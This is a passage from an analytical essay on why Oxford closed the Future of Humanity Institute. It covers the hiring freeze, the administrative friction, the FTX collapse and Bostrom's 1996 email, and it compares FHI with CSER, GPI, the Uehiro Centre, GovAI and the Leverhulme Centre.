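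After FHI closed, Habryka said he wished the two Cambridge centres did not exist. He also said he had changed his mind about some of what he wrote in 2019, and that a full account would take dozens of pages. He has a point that people should be able to criticise an organisation without writing at that length, but without the full account, outsiders have only one reviewed article to go on and must take his word for the rest.

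Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka was confusing FHI's intellectual independence with its administrative fights, most of which had done little to protect that independence. He did not defend CSER's research in detail and agreed that a long exchange about it might not be worth everyone's time, but he pointed out that his papers were online for anyone who wanted to judge them.

### A criticism of FHI's approach

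Habryka thought CSER had moved too far from Bostrom's way of thinking, but Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, thought the whole field was still too close to it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach".

They meant a combination of three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond the limits of human biology. The second is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. The third is strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. Someone who holds all three will think the future could contain an enormous amount of value, and that failing to achieve it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

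If humanity lived comfortably on Earth for a million years without ever developing much more technology, many people would call that a success. On the techno-utopian view, it could count as one of the worst things that ever happened, because it would rule out a far larger and happier posthuman civilisation. Cremer and Kemp objected that a small group with unusual values was deciding what counted as a disaster for everybody. *Democratising Risk*, in the version published in a 2024 anthology (Cremer and Kemp 2024), adds that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to the risks.

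They also worried that governments could misuse these ideas, because almost any emergency power may seem justified if the whole future is at stake. They proposed separating the ethics of extinction from the study of how extinction might happen, adopting newer methods of risk assessment, bringing a wider range of people into the field and making its policy recommendations more democratic.

Several readers disagreed. One replied that people with many different moral views would reach similar conclusions if they thought that most of what matters lies in the future and that we ought to protect it. Another thought it healthy for people with unusual values to specialise in a neglected problem, since people with other values dominate most other fields. These replies weaken the claim that research on extinction depends on transhumanism. They answer the worry about definitions less well, because people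 who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about which futures without extinction count as catastrophes.

Each centre employed one of the paper's authors, so it cannot be read simply as an attack by CSER on FHI. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by CSER's SJ Beard and the philosopher Emile Torres, supports part of the paper's account of the field's history. It divides the field into three waves and describes the first as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

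Cremer said that the paper's authors had lost friends, collaborators and mentors by writing it. In her post announcing it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), she recalled disputes over whether effective altruist funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. She later wrote that her dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite, and that the trouble came more from individuals than from either centre. The fear still shows that universities were not the only source of pressure on researchers. Researchers at a centre that relied on like-minded donors to escape academic convention could become nervous about offending them.

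### Survival and success

Even if Habryka is right that FHI produced better ideas than CSER, that doesn't mean FHI was better at staying open. FHI's influence on how people think about AI is hard to dispute. But nobody has fairly compared the two centres' research. A fair comparison would have to allow for FHI's seven-year head start and for the difference between a bestseller and a paper that volcanologists use.

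FHI's idea of success also made it harder to keep the institute going. Sandberg describes its usual approach as finding a neglected subject, showing that researchers could make progress on it, attracting good people and then letting the work move elsewhere. FHI's AI governance programme followed this path. It started in 2017, grew into the institute's largest team and left in 2021, partly to escape the faculty's restrictions. Even without those restrictions, FHI expected its successful subjects to leave. It therefore needed to keep hiring people to start new ones, but from 2020 it could not hire.

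## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford has never publicly explained why it closed FHI. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Many former staff blame the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, while Ó hÉigeartaigh blames Bostrom at least as much. Critics point to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, but it can't have started the decline, because it became public more than two years after FHI lost permission to hire.

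Ough's book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), which expands his magazine article, gives the fullest history of the breakdown. Most of the dates below come from that chapter and FHI's own documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Ó hÉigeartaigh joins FHI and repairs its relations with the faculty's head of administration |
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the faculty; FHI wins £13.3 million |
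| Late 2020 | The freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses |
| 9 January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the 1996 email with an apology |
| 10 August 2023 | Oxford's investigation ends in his favour |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

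### Small offences

Most of FHI's known offences were minor. Ough reports that staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Large employers usually have sensible reasons for such rules. They have to keep records and protect personal data, and their travel insurance may depend on the risk assessments.

FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor, to make their stay in England easier, and nobody cancelled it afterwards. The faculty ended up paying the monthly charges and, as Ough heard the story, disapproved of FHI's carelessness. The sum can't have been large, but somebody in the faculty presumably had to notice the charge, find out what it was for and get it stopped, and that person had gained nothing from the visit.

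FHI had its own grievances, including that it took 308 emails to release one small grant. At five minutes each, those emails would have taken almost 26 hours. FHI's administrators did some of this work and people in other university offices presumably did the rest, so each side could blame the other for wasting its time. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that the institute once lost a new recruit because the faculty was too slow.

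Friction of this kind tends to escalate. Researchers skip a procedure because it is slow, and an administrator has to sort out the consequences, then checks the next request more carefully, which makes the procedure even slower. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings interrupted this cycle because the faculty's head of administration heard about FHI's plans before they became problems. He thinks he partly rescued relations with the faculty and the Oxford Martin School, "at least temporarily". He later compared the relationship to a failing marriage, in which each partner sees everything the other does in the worst light.

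Bostrom also had a philosophical reason to be impatient. He argued in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that a civilisation spread across space could support so many happy lives that any delay in building it would be an enormous loss. Ough suggests that people who accept this argument may see inefficiency as a serious wrong. But the argument is a poor excuse for skipping risk assessments, because Bostrom concluded in the same paper that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. By that standard, a few hours a month spent maintaining good relations with its host would have been a good use of FHI's time.

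### What changed in 2018?

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse when Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. That year FHI also won its largest grant, launched the Research Scholars Programme and started its doctoral scholarships, so any new chair would have faced an institute that suddenly needed far more from the faculty's administrators. Timpson has not given his side, so his influence cannot be separated from the effects of FHI's growth.

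Bostrom wrote a poem about FHI that year, which Sandberg prints in the institute's final report. The poem describes Oxford as a "big creaky wheel" whose inefficiency leaves "spaces and hiding places" where unusual things can grow. Sandberg often compared Oxford to a coral reef, full of nooks where colourful fish could hide. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he writes that FHI "grew too big for its hole" and then had to live with the danger or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

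Both men seem to have thought FHI was safe partly because it was easy to overlook. The institute could not stay easy to overlook once it had received the largest donation in the faculty's history.

In 2019, some of FHI's staff held a brainstorming session about threats to the institute, adding ideas to a shared document and voting on them. One participant told Ough that many people had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", a phrase that later appeared in FHI's closing statement. Some suggestions specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another worry, that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents, got ten votes, and the participant said the list of threats had stayed private too.

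Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. By then, he said, there were new rules, limits and procedures, all meant "to throw sand into the gears". The faculty may have seen these rules as a normal response to an institute that had grown quickly and kept ignoring the old ones.

### A lost grant and a freeze

Oxford's slowness damaged FHI's work most clearly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first wave, FHI researchers set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which gave policy analysis to officials from several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to produce global medium-range forecasts that could warn of a second wave.

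A philanthropic funder offered to pay for a project's expansion, but the expansion never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project planned to spend it on outside software engineers.

Kulveit told Ough that a crisis moves faster than a university can process a grant, and he began to worry that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. Some of FHI's staff believe that such delays cause deaths. That is hard to establish, because better forecasts save lives only if governments act on them, but a forecast of a second wave is of little use once the wave has arrived.

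The freeze began in late 2020 and covered research scholars as well as staff. Sandberg and the closing statement attribute the freeze to the Faculty of Philosophy, while Ough attributes the ban on hiring to the university. Neither body has published the decision or its reasons.

In early 2023 an anonymous critic, who wanted Bostrom to step down as director, wrote that the freeze was to last until FHI had resolved its administrative problems. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, the faculty was at first trying to force the institute to change, and FHI could in principle have got the freeze lifted. Ough reports that the two sides sometimes negotiated exceptions, which is also consistent with the faculty using its control over hiring as leverage. Former staff, however, believe the purpose was to throttle their work.

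FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Ough gives no date for the request, but he describes it after the start of the freeze and before Cotton-Barratt's resignation in August 2021. According to FHI's staff, it was poorly received. The faculty would have seen FHI as bypassing it, and the vice-chancellor would have seen an outside donor trying to influence how the university ran one of its institutes.

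The freeze shrank FHI gradually, as contracts ran out. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's administration, called it "Death by a thousand paper cuts". Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level, and the AI governance team had already left. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website. At Trajan House, cardboard boxes stayed unopened for months, senior staff came in less often, and the seminars began to tail off.

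### FTX and the 1996 email

In the summer of 2022, it looked as though a new donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, might transform the prospects of everyone at Trajan House. Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and an effective altruist, planned to give large sums to projects meant to improve the long-term future. People from Trajan House, including FHI's staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where he was based. Toby Ord was apparently one of the few who were reluctant to get involved.

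FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The collapse damaged the reputation of effective altruism and organisations close to it, including FHI. It probably made little difference to FHI's budget, since the institute had unspent money and was under a fundraising freeze. Ough imagines that the philosophers were disgruntled but does not quote any of them on this.

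Two months later, Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who had become one of its best-known critics, had found the email, and Bostrom wanted to publish it before Torres did. People on the list had been discussing offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt statements, and his example was the claim that black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he thought was true. He used a racial slur to describe how most people would interpret the sentence. He also said he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly.

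In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He would not say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, because this was not his area of expertise. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics in the usual sense of the word but favoured giving parents wide choice about genetic screening.

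Many readers thought the apology made things worse. Critics objected that he had reprinted the slur and left open the question of genetic differences between races. His defenders thought he was right not to take a position on a scientific question outside his field. A former FHI staff member told Ough that the apology was "insensitive", and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then running CSER, publicly criticised it.

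The Daily Beast, an American news site, soon covered the story as an exclusive. The university and the faculty opened an investigation. On 13 January the Faculty Board published a statement that defended academic freedom but rejected Bostrom's views and condemned racism, according to Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*. The chair sent it to every philosophy student, with advice on where to find support. One student told the newspaper that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students. Some at FHI, however, thought the university was treating their director too harshly.

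The university also suspended Bostrom, which left FHI without a working director until the summer. On 10 August 2023 the investigators wrote that "we do not consider you to be a racist", and that they believed the apology was sincere. Bostrom later quoted them on the page with the apology. The university has not published the full finding, so this excerpt is the main evidence of what they concluded. Bostrom returned to work, but within a few months the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

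### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff discussed at least four ways to save the institute. Each would have dealt with a different problem.

The first idea was to hire a chief executive to work alongside Bostrom. This would have helped if his management was the main problem, and it would have given the faculty someone new to deal with. But FHI would still have needed the faculty's permission to hire, perhaps even to hire the chief executive.

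Another idea was to join one of Oxford's colleges. A college employs its own staff, so FHI could have escaped the faculty while staying in Oxford. But the college would have had to take on an institute with many temporary staff and a difficult reputation. Ough does not say which colleges FHI approached, if any.

FHI got as far as discussing a transfer to the physics department. Physics departments are used to large grants and temporary researchers, so the move could have solved the lack of administrative capacity. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan, but they have not published any evidence. If the faculty did block it, that would be hard to reconcile with the reason Oxford later gave Bostrom, because a faculty too busy to manage FHI should have been happy for physics to take it. The plan may also have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as the physicists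 not wanting an institute that worked mostly on philosophy and AI.

The last option was to leave Oxford altogether, but FHI's staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university. Oxford's name had helped the institute win over officials and academics who might otherwise have ignored it, and a new organisation would have needed its own premises and payroll. By the time the email came out, FHI also had fewer people left to move. A former colleague of Bostrom's was preparing an alternative outside Oxford before the faculty made its final decision, registering the Macrostrategy Research Initiative as a company in August 2023. Bostrom eventually went to work there.

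Ó hÉigeartaigh says he was still working with Oxford to find a solution in 2022, seven years after he left FHI. His account suggests some people at the university were willing to talk two years into the freeze. Nobody has published an account of what Oxford offered or what it asked for in return.

### How the staff found out

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, was at his desk in March 2024 when someone from the university's IT department told him that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. He told Ough that he wasn't surprised to hear it that way. After the staff moved out, the university barred the other organisations in Trajan House from using the empty room.

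Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out". The remaining staff and some friends met in a pub for what they call FHI's wake, where Ord gave the eulogy.

### Bureaucracy or bad management?

Sandberg writes that FHI suffered "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in its final years. Cherwell reported that Bostrom gave a similar explanation and also mentioned a "pressure to conform".

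Oxford was already slow when FHI opened in 2005, and the institute grew to about forty people under much the same bureaucracy, so slowness alone does not explain why relations collapsed after 2018. The word "suffocation" also covers both the 308 emails it took to release a grant and the ban on hiring. The emails may reflect only a clumsy procedure, but somebody had to decide to impose the ban and keep it in place for three years. Former staff infer hostility from that decision. They may be right, but they have not produced a document or a witness from the faculty to support the claim.

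Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the biggest cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of relations with the university. He says Oxford also behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than he would expect from a university that old, with more than 10,000 employees. In his view, Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to be there and benefited from its reputation, so he should have learned to work within its constraints or moved the institute elsewhere.

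Sandberg concedes part of this, writing that FHI several times made "serious missteps" in its communications with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would receive them. He gives no examples, but the appeal to the vice-chancellor seems a likely one. Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI research scholar who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, is harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong, and that stubbornness is more useful in a philosopher than in someone running an institute in a political environment.

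The mismanagement account fits the early dates well. FHI was already quarrelling with the faculty's administrators by 2011, nine years before the freeze, and relations improved when somebody made an effort. The account's main weakness is that there is much less testimony about the period when things went badly wrong, the five years after Ó hÉigeartaigh left in 2015. It also explains the faculty's loss of patience better than the length of the freeze, because a university that wanted to save the institute could have insisted on a new manager and lifted the freeze once one was in place.

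### Did the philosophers dislike the research?

Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, gave Ough a different explanation. He said the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for FHI. Another former member of FHI wondered whether the philosophers were jealous of it, but Ough gives no example.

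The difference in values was there from the beginning, but it probably mattered more after 2015, when large gifts with fewer conditions allowed FHI to care less about publishing in the usual places. The timing is consistent with this difference contributing to the freeze, but there is little evidence that it led directly to it. The faculty's reported complaints are about email accounts, risk assessments and a phone bill. Nobody describes the faculty trying to close FHI because of a particular paper or line of research.

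In its closing statement, Oxford also praised FHI's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue its work. This was partly politeness, but Oxford would have been unlikely to say it if it objected to the subject. Low regard for FHI's research more likely mattered because it left the institute without defenders, since philosophers who thought the work was brilliant might have tolerated many unpaid bills.

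### How much did the scandals matter?

Much of the press coverage of the closure focused on scandal. Cherwell quoted Torres's description of FHI's work as "eugenics on steroids" and recalled the email and Bankman-Fried's fraud, while The Guardian's headline mentioned Bostrom's backing from Elon Musk. None of this coverage contains inside information about Oxford's decision, but the institute's embarrassing few years are a good reason to suspect that reputation played some part.

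That part can only have been limited, because the freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed, and FHI had already lost much of its staff by then. Bostrom says that when he asked the university, it told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But the denial is weak evidence, because the university had just accepted his apology and would have found it awkward to admit that it was closing the institute over the email.

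The email may still have removed FHI's last chance of rescue. By January 2023 the institute needed a new host or a faculty willing to lift the freeze, and either would have had to defend the choice to students and staff who were angry with Bostrom. His suspension then kept him out of any negotiations for about seven months. The university may also have delayed a decision about FHI until it had finished investigating him, which would explain why the contracts decision came so soon after he was cleared. This is a guess from the timing that no one at Oxford has confirmed.

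### Did Oxford lack the capacity?

Oxford reportedly told Bostrom that it lacked "operational bandwidth". That reason is believable for 2018 to 2020, when FHI was trying to spend its largest grant, but less convincing for late 2023, when the institute was a fraction of its former size and had few staff to manage. Oxford may have meant that it did not want to rebuild FHI, since lifting the freeze would have brought back the hiring and the arguments. But Bostrom is the only source for the remark, and he has not published the full conversation.

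Ough also notes that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI. If so, the faculty had room for a new project on a similar subject with different people. But a new lab may need far less administration than FHI did at its peak, and it starts without a history of quarrels. The announcement suggests that capacity was partly a matter of choice, but it doesn't prove that Oxford's explanation was false.

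Ord said at the wake that FHI's closure had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. The dates better fit a chain of causes. Years of bad relations made the faculty less willing to cope with FHI's rapid growth, the hiring freeze then emptied the institute, and the email arrived when it was too weak to survive a scandal. A larger institute on good terms with its faculty could probably have survived the email by finding a new director. If the two sides had still been meeting every month in 2020, a pause in hiring might have lasted only a term.

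## What do other institutes at the two universities show?

In the autumn of 2020, shortly before Oxford stopped FHI from hiring, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran a search that led to contracts for three philosophers. GPI, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources, was also part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and took money from the same foundation as FHI. By the end of 2021 the two were in the same building. But GPI closed too, in July 2025, fifteen months after FHI.

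### Why two centres are not enough

FHI and CSER had different hosts, directors, main donors, boards, buildings and styles of research. Any one of these six differences, or any combination of them, might explain why only FHI closed. That makes 63 possible explanations, all of which fit the two outcomes equally well.

Another institute helps explain FHI's closure if it shared some of FHI's features and survived. Suppose it shared four of the six. Those four can't have been enough to close a centre, alone or in any combination, which rules out 15 of the 63 explanations and leaves 48. Real cases are less clear, because luck matters and institutes rarely share a feature exactly. For example, a faculty may treat a centre with 15 researchers quite differently from one with 40.

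### GPI kept hiring

GPI opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, a philosophy professor. It concentrated at first on a subject very close to FHI's, longtermism, which gives priority to the very distant future.

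The two institutes wrote for different readers, though. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* lists publishing in prestigious journals among the institute's main goals. Niel Bowerman called such papers the philosophy faculty's "currency". GPI also published arguments against its own starting point. David Thorstad, a GPI researcher, argued that longtermism applies to fewer decisions than its supporters think, because we rarely have options that would do enough for the distant future to outweigh everything else.

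GPI worked hard to interest other academics. In 2020–21 it held three online workshops, which 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute attended. It was also preparing a book of essays on longtermism for Oxford University Press, and outside authors had agreed to write 29 of the 33 chapters. No one complained that FHI's research was too "ivory-tower", but GPI's managers worried that their institute's might become so.

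The three new philosophers arrived between August 2021 and January 2022, when FHI's freeze was well under way. The search had started before the freeze or around the same time, so these appointments don't prove much by themselves. But GPI kept hiring, and by late 2024 it had added researchers in AI and psychology.

This makes it hard to blame FHI's freeze on the pandemic, when many universities stopped recruiting, or on a faculty that refused to work with effective altruists. A researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 drew the same contrast with GPI. The researcher also recalled that the faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022, and was confident that the review covered only FHI, but never heard the outcome.

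GPI's experience supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that FHI's own conduct was a large part of the problem. It fits the overload explanation just as well, because GPI was much smaller. GPI had 15 full-time researchers at the start of 2022 and had been hiring three or four postdocs a year, whereas FHI would have needed the faculty to fill or renew about 18 posts a year to spend its largest grant on schedule. GPI was also only two years old when the freeze began, so it had had less time to cause friction.

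### Why did GPI close?

In November 2024, Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and called it "more academically legible" than FHI. GPI closed eight months later. Its farewell page gives the date and a long list of publications but no reason for the closure, and Oxford does not appear to have given one either.

Money may have been part of the reason. Open Philanthropy gave GPI a grant of £2,065,000 for operating costs, and later two more grants totalling £2,395,000. With the original £2 million, that makes almost £6.5 million. But by late 2024 GPI's director was saying that funding was harder to get than before.

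That director was Eva Vivalt, an economist who had taken leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves, as Vivalt (2023) explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt denied that GPI depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily as the foundation's website suggested, and said that a cut to one of GPI's fellowship programmes was mainly meant to save researchers' time. By then Vivalt had resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, one of the three philosophers from the 2020 search, was taking over as acting director.

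People at GPI may also have seen less need for it. Vivalt argued that because academics are tied to their own universities, most work on a successful institute's subject should be expected to happen elsewhere, and said this was already true of global priorities research. Sandberg gave a similar account of FHI's habit of letting go of its successful subjects.

The missing reason for GPI's closure matters to the comparison with FHI. If GPI ran short of money, its case is nearly the reverse of FHI's, since FHI had unspent grants but no permission to hire. GPI's closure would then warn CSER that respectable papers and a tolerant host can't replace a donor. If the faculty or the university chose to end GPI, FHI's former staff would have a stronger argument that Oxford was a bad place for any institute of this kind, however well it behaved.

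The first possibility seems more likely. GPI's farewell page contains nothing like FHI's complaint about "administrative headwinds", and the institute had just lost its director and funding was tighter. But people who hope to work at Oxford again have good reasons not to criticise it publicly.

Some of the research has moved to London. The London School of Economics (LSE) has set up a Global Priorities Research Group, led by Andreas Mogensen, who used to work at GPI. LSE says the group will study how people and institutions should allocate their resources. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* notice offered two postdoctoral jobs, each funded for four years, and closed to applicants on 15 November 2026. The group is part of an established centre for the philosophy of science, so it has the same sort of contracts as FHI had and similarly needs a supportive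 host.

### The Uehiro Centre was promoted

The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics is the best evidence that an externally funded centre could do well in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. It was two years older than FHI and brought in almost as much research money. Its researchers also wrote about human enhancement, a controversial subject.

Oxford's vice-chancellor launched the centre's successor, the Uehiro Oxford Institute, on 1 October 2024, five and a half months after FHI closed, according to the institute's *Our Inauguration* page. The institute belongs to the Humanities Division, one level above the faculty. Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024) attributes the move to the number of disciplines that ethical problems involve. FHI's staff could have made the same argument, because research on extinction also involves many disciplines.

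The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, which had supported the old centre since 2003, paid for the change with a large gift, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Humanities launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues*. So the centre relied on one outside sponsor for two decades and ended up in a stronger position, which weakens the idea that dependence on a single donor ruined FHI.

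The two sponsors may have had quite different effects, however. The Uehiro Centre's research income averaged £1.1 million a year, and the centre had time to become part of its faculty. Open Philanthropy's 2018 package was worth about four times as much a year, and FHI was supposed to spend it all in three years. The Uehiro Centre also taught the faculty's master's course in practical ethics, so the faculty had a use for the centre's staff beyond their research. But the two institutes differed in too many other ways for teaching to be the full explanation.

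The promotion shows that Oxford evidently could move a centre out of the Faculty of Philosophy when it wanted to. FHI had tried to save itself by joining the physics department at some point in the preceding years, but the attempt failed for reasons nobody has established. The Uehiro Centre had a new gift and no scandal, which must have made it much easier to move. Oxford may also have learned from FHI and so given the Uehiro Centre terms in 2024 that no centre could have had in 2021.

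The institute has since changed directors without any visible crisis. Roger Crisp, who directed the centre during the transition, is stepping down after three years but staying on as a researcher. A colleague, Professor Douglas, is taking over as interim director, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*. CSER also relied on an interim director in 2023.

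In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy contained FHI, GPI and the Uehiro Centre, but by August 2025 it contained none of them. These losses don't necessarily reflect badly on the faculty, because the Uehiro Centre left for something better and nobody knows why GPI closed. The faculty still supports research centres, and it gave its Institute for Ethics in AI permanent posts, which FHI never had.

### GovAI left Oxford

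The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) comes closest to an experiment, because it left FHI but kept many of the same people and donors. It began as part of FHI in 2018, growing out of an Oxford programme and an older research group at Yale, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

FHI's troubles are only part of the reason GovAI left Oxford. According to GovAI's announcement, the immediate cause was that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and told GovAI that its status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment at the university. GovAI had already been considering independence, partly because a nonprofit would have much less administration, and most of its members worked outside Oxford.

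Oxford had therefore tied a centre's future to one person's job two years before it refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone but Bostrom, who was suspended. Such a rule is reasonable when a university wants somebody to be accountable, but it also means a centre can lose its place because its director's career changes.

GovAI could hire as soon as it became independent. When it relaunched, it advertised for research fellows and for a chief of staff, who would take over many of the director's responsibilities. It was in the same building as its parent institute, FHI, which could not recruit. Open Philanthropy was among GovAI's funders, and GovAI's acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI. People from FHI could evidently still find donors and applicants, so it was the university's restrictions that kept FHI small.

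GovAI changed its management as well as its host, so its success doesn't show that FHI would have thrived outside Oxford under Bostrom. Interest in AI governance was also growing quickly. An institute studying anthropics or the limits of space colonisation might have been hurt more by losing Oxford's name.

Leaving Oxford also raised a question about GovAI's independence, which a university can answer more easily. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies while an employee of one helped to lead it. GovAI replied that staff would withdraw from decisions where they had a conflict of interest, and that it did not take money from private companies. By the relaunch, Dafoe had become president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel was running the organisation.

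Garfinkel still ran GovAI in September 2025, according to the organisation. By then its alumni had gone to work for governments and the leading AI companies, and it had survived longer outside Oxford than inside it.

### A second survivor at Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI, opened in 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million. It is still open in 2026 and, like CSER, is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

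The Leverhulme Centre's survival weakens two explanations of CSER's. The Leverhulme Centre has a narrower subject than either CSER or FHI, so a centre evidently doesn't need to study risks as varied as volcanoes and crop failures to last at Cambridge. It also didn't need a long list of donors, because it started with one very large grant.

The survival of two Cambridge centres is weak evidence that Cambridge treats its centres better than Oxford does. One of them has had ten years of guaranteed money, so it has rarely had to ask the university for much. By its original terms the grant runs out in 2026, and the centre's harder years may be about to begin. Two centres are also a very small sample. If Cambridge closed three in every ten centres like these, both would still survive about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

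The table sets out the four institutes.

| Institute | Host | Main funder | Teaching or training | Leadership | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy | Doctoral scholarships; training for young economists | Greaves, Vivalt, then Bales as acting director | Closed in July 2025 |
| Uehiro Centre | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy; its successor is in the Humanities Division | Uehiro Foundation | Master's course in practical ethics | Crisp, then Douglas as interim director | Became the Uehiro Oxford Institute in October 2024 |
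| GovAI | FHI until 2021, then independent | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Fellowships for junior researchers | Dafoe, then Garfinkel | Running as a nonprofit in September 2025 |
| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge's ITH | Leverhulme Trust | Master's courses in AI ethics | Stephen Cave was director in 2019 | Open in 2026 |

As the outcomes column shows, whether an institute survived can depend on what counts as survival. The Uehiro Centre no longer exists under that name, but its sponsor and director carried on. GovAI continued its work outside its former university. FHI's research has also continued in many places, but Oxford has no successor institute with the same staff and purpose.

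### CSER is younger than FHI was when it closed

CSER turned fourteen in November 2026. FHI was fourteen in 2019, when it had about 40 staff and had recently won the largest grant in its faculty's history. The freeze came a year later, and FHI closed at eighteen.

Anyone comparing the two centres in 2019 would probably have expected FHI to last longer. CSER was seven years old and had only just survived the end of its first big grant. GPI closed at seven, so reaching fourteen is an achievement for a centre of this kind, but it does not yet prove that CSER will last longer than FHI did.

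The age gap is wider if we count from when each centre's researchers started. Anders Sandberg started at FHI in January 2006, while CSER's first postdoctoral researcher arrived in September 2015. By that measure CSER is eleven. FHI reached that age in 2017, before it received its largest grant and before the arrival of the faculty chair whom its former staff blame for much of the trouble.

Some threats to a centre take years to appear, though age alone doesn't close one. Founders retire, donors move on to other causes, and small quarrels with a host can accumulate for years before anyone acts on them. Five of CSER's jobs are due to end between late 2028 and September 2029, when the centre will be sixteen. In about 2031, it will be as old as FHI was when it closed.
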